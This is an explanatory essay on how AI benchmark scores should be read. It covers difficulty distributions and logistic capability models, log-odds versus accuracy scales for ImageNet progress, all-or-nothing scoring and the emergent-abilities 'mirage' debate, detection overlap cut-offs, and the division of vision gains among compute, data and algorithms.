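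If a benchmark has many more easy images than hard ones, or the reverse, its S-curve would be lopsided. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty without using an AI system. They flashed 4,771 images at people for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and looked for the shortest flash at which half the viewers could name the object. Few images needed long viewing in either ImageNet or ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their own homes. Nearly 90% of the score on these tests comes from images that are easy for people.

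The images that are hard for people are only partly the ones that are hard for machines. If they were the same, scores would climb quickly through the many easy images and then slowly through the few hard ones. But people find the two sets about equally difficult, while AI systems do much worse on ObjectNet. Viewing time is therefore a rough guide to how difficulty for machines varies across images, which is what shapes the curve of record scores.

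Small tests can have ranges of difficulty with no questions at all. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated question difficulties for 25 tests of language models and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the widest gap between questions covers 18% of the range, and the five widest together cover half. HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks, has a gap nearly as wide as AIME24's widest. Sun and colleagues prove that if a system improves only at difficulties inside such a gap, its score may not change at all, however often one repeats the test.

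This is a worst case. In the item response model, a more capable system also does a little better on questions on either side of the gap, so the score keeps rising, but more slowly, unless the gap is very wide. ImageNet has 50,000 images, so it is much less likely to have gaps.

### Steady capability and steep scores

Ho and colleagues' formula for the score on a whole test, σ(α(C − D)), follows the same logic. Suppose a system answers a question correctly only when its capability, C, exceeds the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly fatter tails) centred on D. The system's score is then the share of questions with difficulty below C, which is exactly σ(α(C − D)), or 50% when C = D. The standard deviation of the difficulties is 1.81/α, so a large α means tightly bunched questions and a steep curve.

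Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test language models in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and ImageNet is not among them. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each. Because it relies on this overlap, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if C and D shift by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and α shrinks in proportion. To fix the units, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

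Ho and colleagues used no dates in the fit. When they plotted capability against release date, the best models had improved roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42 units a year, and there are signs of a faster pace since 2024.

With a steady pace, the time a test takes to go from 10% to 90% depends only on α. The log-odds at 10% and 90% are −2.197 and 2.197, which are 4.39 apart, so

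$$\text{years from 10\% to 90\%} = \frac{4.39}{\alpha \times 0.55}.$$

That comes to 2 years for α = 4 and 4 years for α = 2. In yearly scores, counting from the moment the best system reaches 50%:

| Years from the midpoint | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if α = 4 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Score if α = 2 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The same systems were scored on both tests. On the steeper one, they would pass any human baseline between 15% and 85% within a two-year window, and scores recorded yearly would show gains of 40 points. Given the uncertainty in the pace alone, that window could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 years long.

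Slopes differ this much between real benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute where several of the study's researchers work, maintains an index based on the same formula, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A quick rise on ARC-AGI is therefore not evidence that AI is improving faster at grid puzzles than at machine learning.

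*A benchmark is a sensor* points out a trade-off for test designers. With a fixed number of questions, they can choose questions of similar difficulty, which separates similar systems precisely, or spread the difficulties out, which keeps the test useful for longer but adds noise.

The fit assumes a logistic curve, so none of this is evidence that scores follow one. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line clipped at 0 and 100%, the shape that an even spread of difficulties would give. The clipped line fit about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-curve, though another measure of fit slightly favoured the S-curve. The data support a middle stretch in which scores rise with capability and flat stretches at either end, but they don't show whether the change between them is gradual or abrupt.

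The straight line over time is a more substantial finding because the method doesn't force it, though it still depends on the capability scale. Stretching the upper part of the scale could make progress appear to accelerate, but the curves of the harder tests would then no longer have the same symmetrical shape as those of the easier ones. The line is straight on the scale that gives all 38 tests the same basic shape, which is a reasonable way to choose a scale, but not the only one.

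A more basic objection is that one number can't describe a system's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about recognising places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the second. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both, and it uses four abilities instead of one. This matters less for a single narrow test such as ImageNet, because C only has to represent skill at that test.

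### Floors from guessing

The formula runs from 0 to 100%, but random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%. Item response models account for this with a floor c, which makes the probability of a correct answer c + (1 − c)σ(C − b). *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) explains that the floor raises the midpoint to (1 + c)/2. With four options, the midpoint is 62.5% and the whole curve is a quarter less steep.

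Ignoring the floor also distorts log-odds. If a system's capability rises in steps of two units on a four-option test, from four units below the difficulty of the questions to four above, its score goes from 26% to 34%, 62.5%, 91% and 99%. The log-odds of these scores rise by 0.36, 1.18, 1.81 and 1.97, so steady progress appears to accelerate. Rescaling the score p to (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the floor (25% here), before taking log-odds removes this distortion.

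Models can score below the level expected from random guessing. Epoch AI found some that scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would average 25%, because they failed to give their answers in the required format. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correction for guessing is negligible.

### Constantin's correction

The choice of scale led the blogger Sarah Constantin to change her mind about image recognition. In January 2017, she reviewed progress across several areas of AI in *Performance Trends in AI* and concluded that gains in image recognition were levelling off as computers reached human accuracy. She thought ImageNet accuracy was plausibly an S-shaped curve.

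Constantin soon withdrew the claim. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in accuracy have to shrink near that limit, however good the progress. When she used the negative logarithm of the error instead, the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly linear, with a jump in 2012. In a follow-up post, she plotted six image recognition benchmarks this way. All showed continued improvement except possibly MNIST, where the best error had fallen from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years but only to 0.21% within twenty.

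Her reason for the correction was sound, but the claim she withdrew was partly right, because the slowdown after 2015 also appears on her new scale. The table below compares the two periods on five scales, using the error rates of the ImageNet winners.

| Scale | Gain per year, 2011–2015 | Gain per year, 2015–2017 | Later pace relative to earlier | Year of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 5.6 | 0.66 | 12% | 2012 |
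| Probit | 0.29 | 0.10 | 35% | 2012 |
| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.24 | 42% | 2015 |
| Negative log of error | 0.49 | 0.23 | 47% | 2015 |
| Inverse of error | 6.0 | 8.2 | 136% | 2015 |

Progress in raw accuracy almost stopped after 2015. On the three middle scales, it slowed to between a third and a half of its former pace, so most of the apparent collapse came from using a percentage scale, and the rest was a real slowdown on all three. Progress sped up when measured by the inverse of the error.

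The probit and log-odds rows differ on whether AlexNet's year or ResNet's brought the larger gain. The S-curves behind the two scales are hard to tell apart by eye, but they differ at the ends. The steps from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9% are nearly equal in log-odds (2.40 and 2.31), but on the probit scale the second is a quarter smaller than the first. Whether 2012 brought the contest's largest gain depends on how thin the tail of hard images is, and nobody has measured that well enough to decide.

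### Which scale for which purpose

Raw accuracy is the right scale when every mistake matters equally. For someone sorting a million holiday photographs, progress really does slow down, because going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves 90,000 corrections and going from 99% to 99.9% saves only 9,000 more.

The inverse of the error rate is a useful measure for tasks that require long runs without a mistake. If errors are independent, a system with 90% accuracy has an even chance of labelling about 7 images in a row correctly. At 99% accuracy the run is about 69 images, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A maker of driving software might reasonably consider the step from 99% to 99.9% the larger improvement.

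A logarithmic scale is better than either for judging whether a field is keeping up its pace on one test. Log error and log-odds are nearly the same at high accuracy, so Constantin's choice of log error made little difference on ImageNet, but they differ at low accuracy. A rise from 1% to 10% adds 2.40 in log-odds, as much as a rise from 90% to 99%, but changes log error by less than 0.1. A record that starts near zero would therefore seem to accelerate in log error even if capability rose steadily, so log-odds are the safer choice there.

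Log-odds alone aren't enough to compare the pace of progress on two tests, because the tests may have different slopes. A year's progress of 0.55 units of capability adds 2.2 to the log-odds on a test with a slope of α = 4, but 1.1 on one with α = 2. The comparison requires estimating the slopes and measuring progress in capability itself, as Ho and colleagues do. Even then, a steady rise on one scale may be exponential on another. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index. But when the index was launched, each 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

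Scales that stretch the top of the accuracy range also magnify the noise there. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, chance alone typically moves the log-odds by about 0.03. With 21 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, it moves them by about 0.22, more than the ImageNet record gained in all of 2016.

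## How scoring rules make gradual gains look sudden

A benchmark's average score usually rises smoothly because its questions differ in difficulty and systems start getting them right at different times. But if an answer has several parts and earns credit only when every part is right, the score can stay near zero for a long time while the parts improve, and then climb quickly.

Suppose an answer has L parts, and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For ten parts:

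| Accuracy on each part | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

Raising the score on each part from 50% to 80% adds less than 11 points to the full score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds about 80.

The formula exaggerates the effect if mistakes tend to occur in the same answers, because more answers then have no mistakes. If all ten parts always succeed or fail together, 80% accuracy on each part means that 80% of answers are entirely correct.

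Even when mistakes are independent, a rule that requires every part to be correct delays the rise in the score much more than it steepens it. If the log-odds of getting each part right grow steadily, accuracy on a single part rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39 units of log-odds. The full score on ten parts makes the same rise over 3.20 units, and no number of parts brings this below about 3.08. But when accuracy on each part has reached 50%, the full score is still 0.1%, which will usually show as zero on a test of 100 questions.

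### The mirage argument

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of metric.

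They start from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token (a short piece of text, such as a digit). If the loss falls as a power of the model's size N, the chance of getting L tokens right is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where c and α are constants. In this formula, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models but makes it no steeper on a logarithmic size axis. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, for example, a five-digit answer needs a model about 200 times larger to match the accuracy on a single digit. A sudden leap on the graph therefore owes a lot to the flat stretch before it and to how few model sizes anyone has tested. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues examined had four available sizes, and the largest was 26 times the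 size of the next.

These models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Their accuracy on exact answers jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many digits one would have to change, add or delete to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers.

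They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice. That figure would be weak evidence that the metrics cause the leaps if nearly all the tasks used them. A better test kept the tasks and models fixed and changed only the metric. For Google's LaMDA models, leaps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

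### Leaps made to order in image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to create such leaps on purpose. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had seen the abilities of vision models change abruptly. Their claim was about changes that appear as models within one family get larger, so AlexNet's win, which came from a change of method, is not a counterexample.

One experiment trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the network grew, its accuracy on single digits followed an ordinary S-curve. The researchers then scored it on sets of K digits, counting a set as correct only if the network got every digit right. With K at 6, 8 or 10, the score stayed low and then jumped, especially when they plotted only a few network sizes. Because the digits in a set are drawn independently, the score has to be p^K, where p is the accuracy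 on single digits, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic more than it tests a theory.

In another experiment, transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, received a sequence of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, with labels, and had to classify them. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with the number of parameters. When a sequence counted as correct only if all its characters were right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The published graph shows this for three characters.

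The remaining experiment used a cut-off instead of a sequence. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes a picture through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a family of these on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the middle layer widened. They then defined a "reconstruction ability" as the share of test images with an error below a cut-off c:

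$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2 < c\big].$$

N is the number of test images, x_n is an image, and x̂_n is the network's copy of it. For some values of c, including 0.003 and 0.004, the share stayed low and then rose abruptly.

This is the most informative of the three because the outcome wasn't guaranteed. A cut-off produces a sudden jump only if many images cross it at about the same network size. If their errors had been widely spread, the share of images past the cut-off would have risen gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that when a benchmark reports how often a hidden score exceeds a threshold, the benchmark's results can change sharply even if the score's distribution moves smoothly.

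The experiments prove that the choice of metric can make gradual gains look sudden, but not that it caused any particular jump in published results. ImageNet's classification score is less prone to this effect than the metrics invented for the experiments, because it counts each image separately and the images vary widely in difficulty.

### Boxes that almost fit

Object detection has a cut-off in its standard score. Under the PASCAL rule, a box with an overlap of 0.49 earns nothing and one with 0.51 earns full credit. Return to Russakovsky and colleagues' example of a 10 × 10 pixel object inside a 20 × 20 box, and suppose that better detectors gradually shrink the box around the object:

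| Width of the square box, in pixels | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first five pixels of improvement leave the score at zero, and the sixth raises it to the maximum. The last four don't change it, so the rule also hides progress beyond the cut-off.

How strict the rule is depends on the size of the object. The same margin of five pixels on every side of a 100 × 100 object gives an overlap of 0.83, which passes easily. PASCAL's organisers dealt with tiny objects by marking them "difficult" and leaving them out of the score. ImageNet's classes included nails and ping-pong balls, so its organisers lowered the cut-off instead:

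$$\text{cut-off} = \min\!\left(0.5,\; \frac{wh}{(w+10)(h+10)}\right),$$

where w and h are the object's width and height in pixels. For the 10 × 10 object this gives exactly 0.25. The formula makes a difference only for objects smaller than about 25 × 25 pixels, which were 5.5% of the objects in the detection validation set.

Overlaps vary across a test set, so the score moves gradually unless many boxes lie just below the threshold. The 2015 drop in ImageNet localisation error, from 25.3% to 9.0%, might be such a case. The best classifier of 2014 missed the label on only 6.7% of images, so most of that year's localisation errors probably came from the boxes. If many of those boxes had overlaps of about 0.4, modestly better boxes could have produced much of the drop. We can't tell from the winning error rates, because they don't include the overlaps.

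### Breaks that remain under smooth measures

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported leaps were artefacts, not that real leaps are impossible. Later work largely agrees. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) lists both metric thresholds and real breaks as reasons task scores can be hard to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the metric explains some leaps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

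Some of the best evidence for real breaks comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same data and compared the models' training loss with their scores on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four tasks were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then began to rise.

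For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, and the break remained. The Brier score did improve before the break, but it can improve without a model learning any answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one option, and is right a quarter of the time, has a Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer. A continuous measure can therefore suggest gradual progress where there was none. This might also explain some of the gradual improvement in the smooth LaMDA curves.

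Du and colleagues did not apply a continuous measure to the mathematics problems, so all-or-nothing scoring may be part of the explanation there. Scores also climbed gradually after the break, so the break is a change of slope at a particular loss rather than a jump.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, offered a formula for such changes of slope. An ordinary power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, apart from the limit it approaches. Theirs joins several straight stretches with smooth bends. With one bend it is

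$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f},$$

where y is the error or loss and x is whatever is growing, such as the number of training images. The limit is a, and b sets the starting height. The slope is c₀ well before the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well after it. A small f makes the bend sharp.

With enough bends, this formula can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a good fit proves little. They therefore tested whether it could predict results left out of the fit. For vision, they used 72 combinations of network and task, in which networks trained on increasing numbers of images had to learn new classes from a few examples each. The formula gave the best predictions on 69% of them, while the best of four older formulas did so on 14%. This is good evidence that scaling curves for vision bend, but weak evidence of leaps,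 because the paper counts any curve with at least one bend as "emergent", which includes nearly every graph it shows.

In one example of a sharp break, a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without noise, the fit still needed data up to 415 examples, right next to the break. The test loss on the same task also had two breaks during training, even though loss is a continuous measure.

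*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) still uses a variant of the idea, fitting losses with the sum of a constant and two power laws. If both power terms are positive, their sum can only bend towards slower improvement on logarithmic axes, so it can't represent a sudden gain.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied to the broken-law account by arguing that an unbroken power law is enough to produce apparent leaps under a harsh metric. They allowed that each explanation could be true of different abilities.

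### One run or many

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, dispute both sides. They trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Averaging over all the seeds would have shown a fairly smooth rise, but a researcher who trained only one model per size would often have seen a leap.

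The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its worst loss on any one digit, which is continuous, so the exact-match rule did not create them. Two groups also appeared in 80 retrainings of a small published language model after a random reset of its last layer. Some runs scored close to 0% on multiple-choice questions because they never learned the answer format, and others reached 25% or more. Guessing would give 25%, so much of that difference comes from learning the format. A statistical test rejected a single peak in the distribution of the loss as well (p < 0.001).

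The longer additions also required a minimum number of layers. No one-layer model managed them, and successful runs first appeared at three layers, though most runs succeeded only in much deeper models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that models similarly need a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task at a given difficulty.

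A benchmark's record curve would leap as soon as one run landed in the successful group, even if the typical run still failed.

### Testing for a real break

The easiest way to check whether a scoring rule made a gain look sudden is to rescore the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, and to mark the score that a system with no knowledge could reach on that measure. For multiple-choice tests, the measure has to include the probabilities of the wrong options, because a model that raises the right option from 20% to 30% still fails the question if a wrong one rises to 35%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify these shifts among wrong options as a reason such scores are hard to predict.

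Changing the cut-off can help show whether a leap comes from the scoring rule. If the hidden score rises smoothly, a stricter cut-off makes the leap come later. If the hidden score itself jumps, the leap comes at the same time for every cut-off within the range of the jump. If detection results leapt in the same year at overlap cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the leap would be hard to attribute to the scoring rule.

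Testing with more questions will show whether a model that scores zero has a true accuracy of zero or one too low for a smaller test to detect. Testing more model sizes near the jump will show whether it is a steep slope sampled at too few points. Repeating runs with different seeds can show whether all models change at that size or only the odds of success do.

It also helps to look at the parts of an average separately. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found, on six language datasets, that as models grew, they at first got worse at hard questions and better at easy ones. Both trends then reversed. They partly cancelled out, which kept the total flat before the apparent leap. Conversely, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found abrupt learning on individual examples, but the average loss was smooth because the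 breakthroughs came at different times.

A sudden change is more convincing if unrelated measures change together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted abruptly at the same time. This is evidence that small models can change abruptly during training, but it doesn't show abrupt changes between model sizes or between years.

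For an old contest, most of these checks are impossible unless somebody kept the systems' original outputs.

### When the cut-off matters anyway

An all-or-nothing score may distort the pace of improvement but still be the score a user needs. A machine that reads each digit with 90% accuracy gets only 43% of eight-digit account numbers right, while one with 99.8% accuracy per digit gets 98% right. A bank could use only the second machine, because a mostly correct account number is no use to it. For a detector, the useful cut-off depends on the job. A robot's gripper may need a much tighter box than a program that counts cars, and there is no reason to set the cut-off at an overlap of exactly 0.5 for either one.

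Long tasks are the most demanding case because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. But by step 15, even the best model in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

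Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, so applying the p^L formula to the first step's accuracy would have overestimated success on the whole task. The decline was partly due to the models' own mistakes, since they made more errors after the researchers planted errors in their earlier answers. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this weakness. When tested on how many steps they could do in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. GPT-5 would therefore usually finish a job of 1,000 such steps correctly, while Claude 4 Sonnet usually would not.

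## What drove the gains: computing power, data and algorithms

An image classifier's score depends on the computation used to train it, the labelled pictures it learns from, and how efficiently its design and training method use both. All three improved after 2012, often in the same system. Separating their effects requires either a statistical model of many published systems or new experiments that change one input at a time.

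### Accuracy as a product of two S-curves

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took the statistical route with 124 systems tested on ImageNet. Their model treats top-1 accuracy as the product of two logistic terms,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(z),$$

where x is effective compute and z is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With their estimates filled in,

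$$x = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute}),$$
$$z = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.063\,\ln(\text{data}).$$

"Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations in training and "data" is the number of training images, each as a multiple of AlexNet's (4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and 1.28 million images). For AlexNet in 2012, both logarithms are zero, leaving only the constants 0.889 and 1.783. The 0.159 is what a year of better algorithms adds to effective compute. The matching figure for data, 0.019, is too small to distinguish from zero. The last number in each line is the return on using more compute or data.

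When both terms are close to 1, the error is roughly e^(−x) + e^(−z), where the first part is due to too little compute and the second to too little data. Ten times the compute cuts the first part by 30%, while ten times the images cuts the second by only 14%.

The point estimates give the following accuracies:

| Inputs | Compute term | Data term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's, with 2012 algorithms | 70.9% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
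| AlexNet's, with 2020 algorithms | 89.7% | 87.4% | 78.4% |
| 2020 algorithms, 1,000 times the compute | 96.2% | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| 2020 algorithms, 1,000,000 times the compute | 98.6% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| 2020 algorithms, 1,000 times the compute and the images | 96.2% | 91.5% | 88.0% |

The first thousandfold increase in compute adds 5.7 points and the next adds 2.2. The data term caps the score at 87.4%, however much compute is added. The model therefore produces a plateau without any slowdown in algorithms or budgets. The plateau also appears in log-odds, where the two increases add 0.37 and 0.17, so it could explain some of the ImageNet slowdown that remained after the change of scale.

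Extended to 2025, the formula gives a limit of 88.4% for networks trained only on the contest's images. A2Mamba-L reached 86.7% that year, just below the limit, which is mildly encouraging for a formula fitted in 2022. But the formula has no separate term for faulty labels or ambiguous pictures. If those also limit scores, the fit probably attributed some of their effect to a shortage of data.

The model is rough even at its starting point. Erdil and Besiroglu's data put AlexNet at about 63%, more than two points above the fitted value. (A single AlexNet network scores 56.5%, so their figure probably comes from an average of several.)

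### Dividing the credit

In this model, the share of a gain due to algorithms depends on whether algorithms or compute improve first. For the step from 60.7% to 84.0% in the table, improving the algorithms first adds 17.7 points, and the compute then adds 5.7. If the compute comes first, it adds 14.3 points and the algorithms add 9.1. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. By this method, algorithms account for 13.4 points, or 57% of the gain, and compute for the other 43%.

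For pairs of real systems they report these shares:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were trained on the same number of images as AlexNet, so data's share of the gains is zero in the first two rows. BiT-L, a large residual network, and ViT-H/14, an early vision transformer, were first trained on a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Measuring the gains in log-odds barely changes the shares.

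The share credited to algorithms falls from 65% to 25% because compute and data grew so much more between the later systems. The model assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so the drop isn't evidence that researchers were running out of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu say that they chose a constant rate because they had too few systems, most of them recent, to estimate a separate one for each year.

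The gains credited to "algorithms" also include anything else that improved over time. The model counts images without regard to their quality, so better pictures or cleaner labels would appear as algorithmic progress. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, for example, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) replaced Google's set of 300 million training images with a newer set of 3 billion, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one point with the same model and length of training. The gain appeared before the network had seen its first 300 million images, so less repetition can't be the only reason.

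### How fast algorithms improved

Dividing the yearly gain from algorithms by the return on compute gives the rate at which compute requirements fall. The point estimates imply that these requirements halve about every 8 months (12 × ln 2 × 0.154/0.159). When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled data, the halving time averaged 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained open-source versions of well-known networks until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy (79.1% in their version) and counted the operations this took. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have brought an elevenfold gain over the same period.

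Training took less computation because newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and, in some cases, less arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but about 2.6 times more arithmetic in each, so its training took 4.3 times less computation overall. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network behind the factor of 44, needed 22 times fewer passes and half the arithmetic in each. Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including sparser connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range during training. They didn't measure the effect of each change separately.

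The factor of 44 depends on training details that have little to do with algorithms in the usual sense. AlexNet took 62 passes through its training data to reach 78.8% and another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured saving would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks reduce their learning steps more smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while hardly changing final accuracy.

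A halving every 9 months would have cut the requirement about 650-fold in seven years, so the two estimates are far apart, although the wide interval around the first includes the second. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target and makes algorithmic progress look slow. In their model, the halving time does depend on the accuracy one chooses:

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | 60% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
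|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time, in months | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The data term explains this. It limits accuracy however much compute is used, and close to that limit a small improvement in the use of data replaces a large amount of compute. With AlexNet's images and 2012 algorithms, the limit is 85.6%, so an accuracy of 86% is out of reach. By 2020 the limit has risen to 87.4%, and 86% becomes possible with about 360,000 times AlexNet's compute. A year later the limit is only 0.2 points higher, but the compute required has fallen sevenfold, to about 52,000 times AlexNet's. For a target of 60%, the requirement falls only threefold that year.

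This explains the right-hand end of the table but not the disagreement with Hernandez and Brown. At 60% accuracy, the model still gives a halving time of under 8 months, less than half of their 16. They also tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found a tenfold saving in computing power over four years. They report a halving time of 17 months, although those rounded figures imply 14 or 15. Either way, the pace was about the same as at AlexNet's level, which is consistent with the nearly flat left side of the table.

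Other differences probably matter more. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which made the old network look more efficient. Designers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly. Both effects shrink the measured gain. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate may also be biased, because it assumes that everyone in a given year had equally good algorithms. If the groups with the largest budgets also had the best methods, the model could attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute, or the reverse.

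### Why the break came in 2012

Neither estimate includes the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown measure from the point when AlexNet reached its score, and nobody knows how much computation the hand-designed methods of 2011 would have needed to match that score, or whether they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown suspect that when a system does something for the first time, the unmeasured saving in computation may be a hundredfold or more.

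Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* names three separate ingredients of the leap: the ImageNet collection, which attracted little attention after its release in 2009; CUDA, Nvidia's software for running ordinary calculations on graphics processors, which met with scepticism when announced in 2006; and decades of work on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton and others. AlexNet needed all three. PASCAL's 11,540 pictures would have been far too few to train its 60 million parameters. Training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations over about a week, so its two graphics processors together had to perform almost 800 billion a second.

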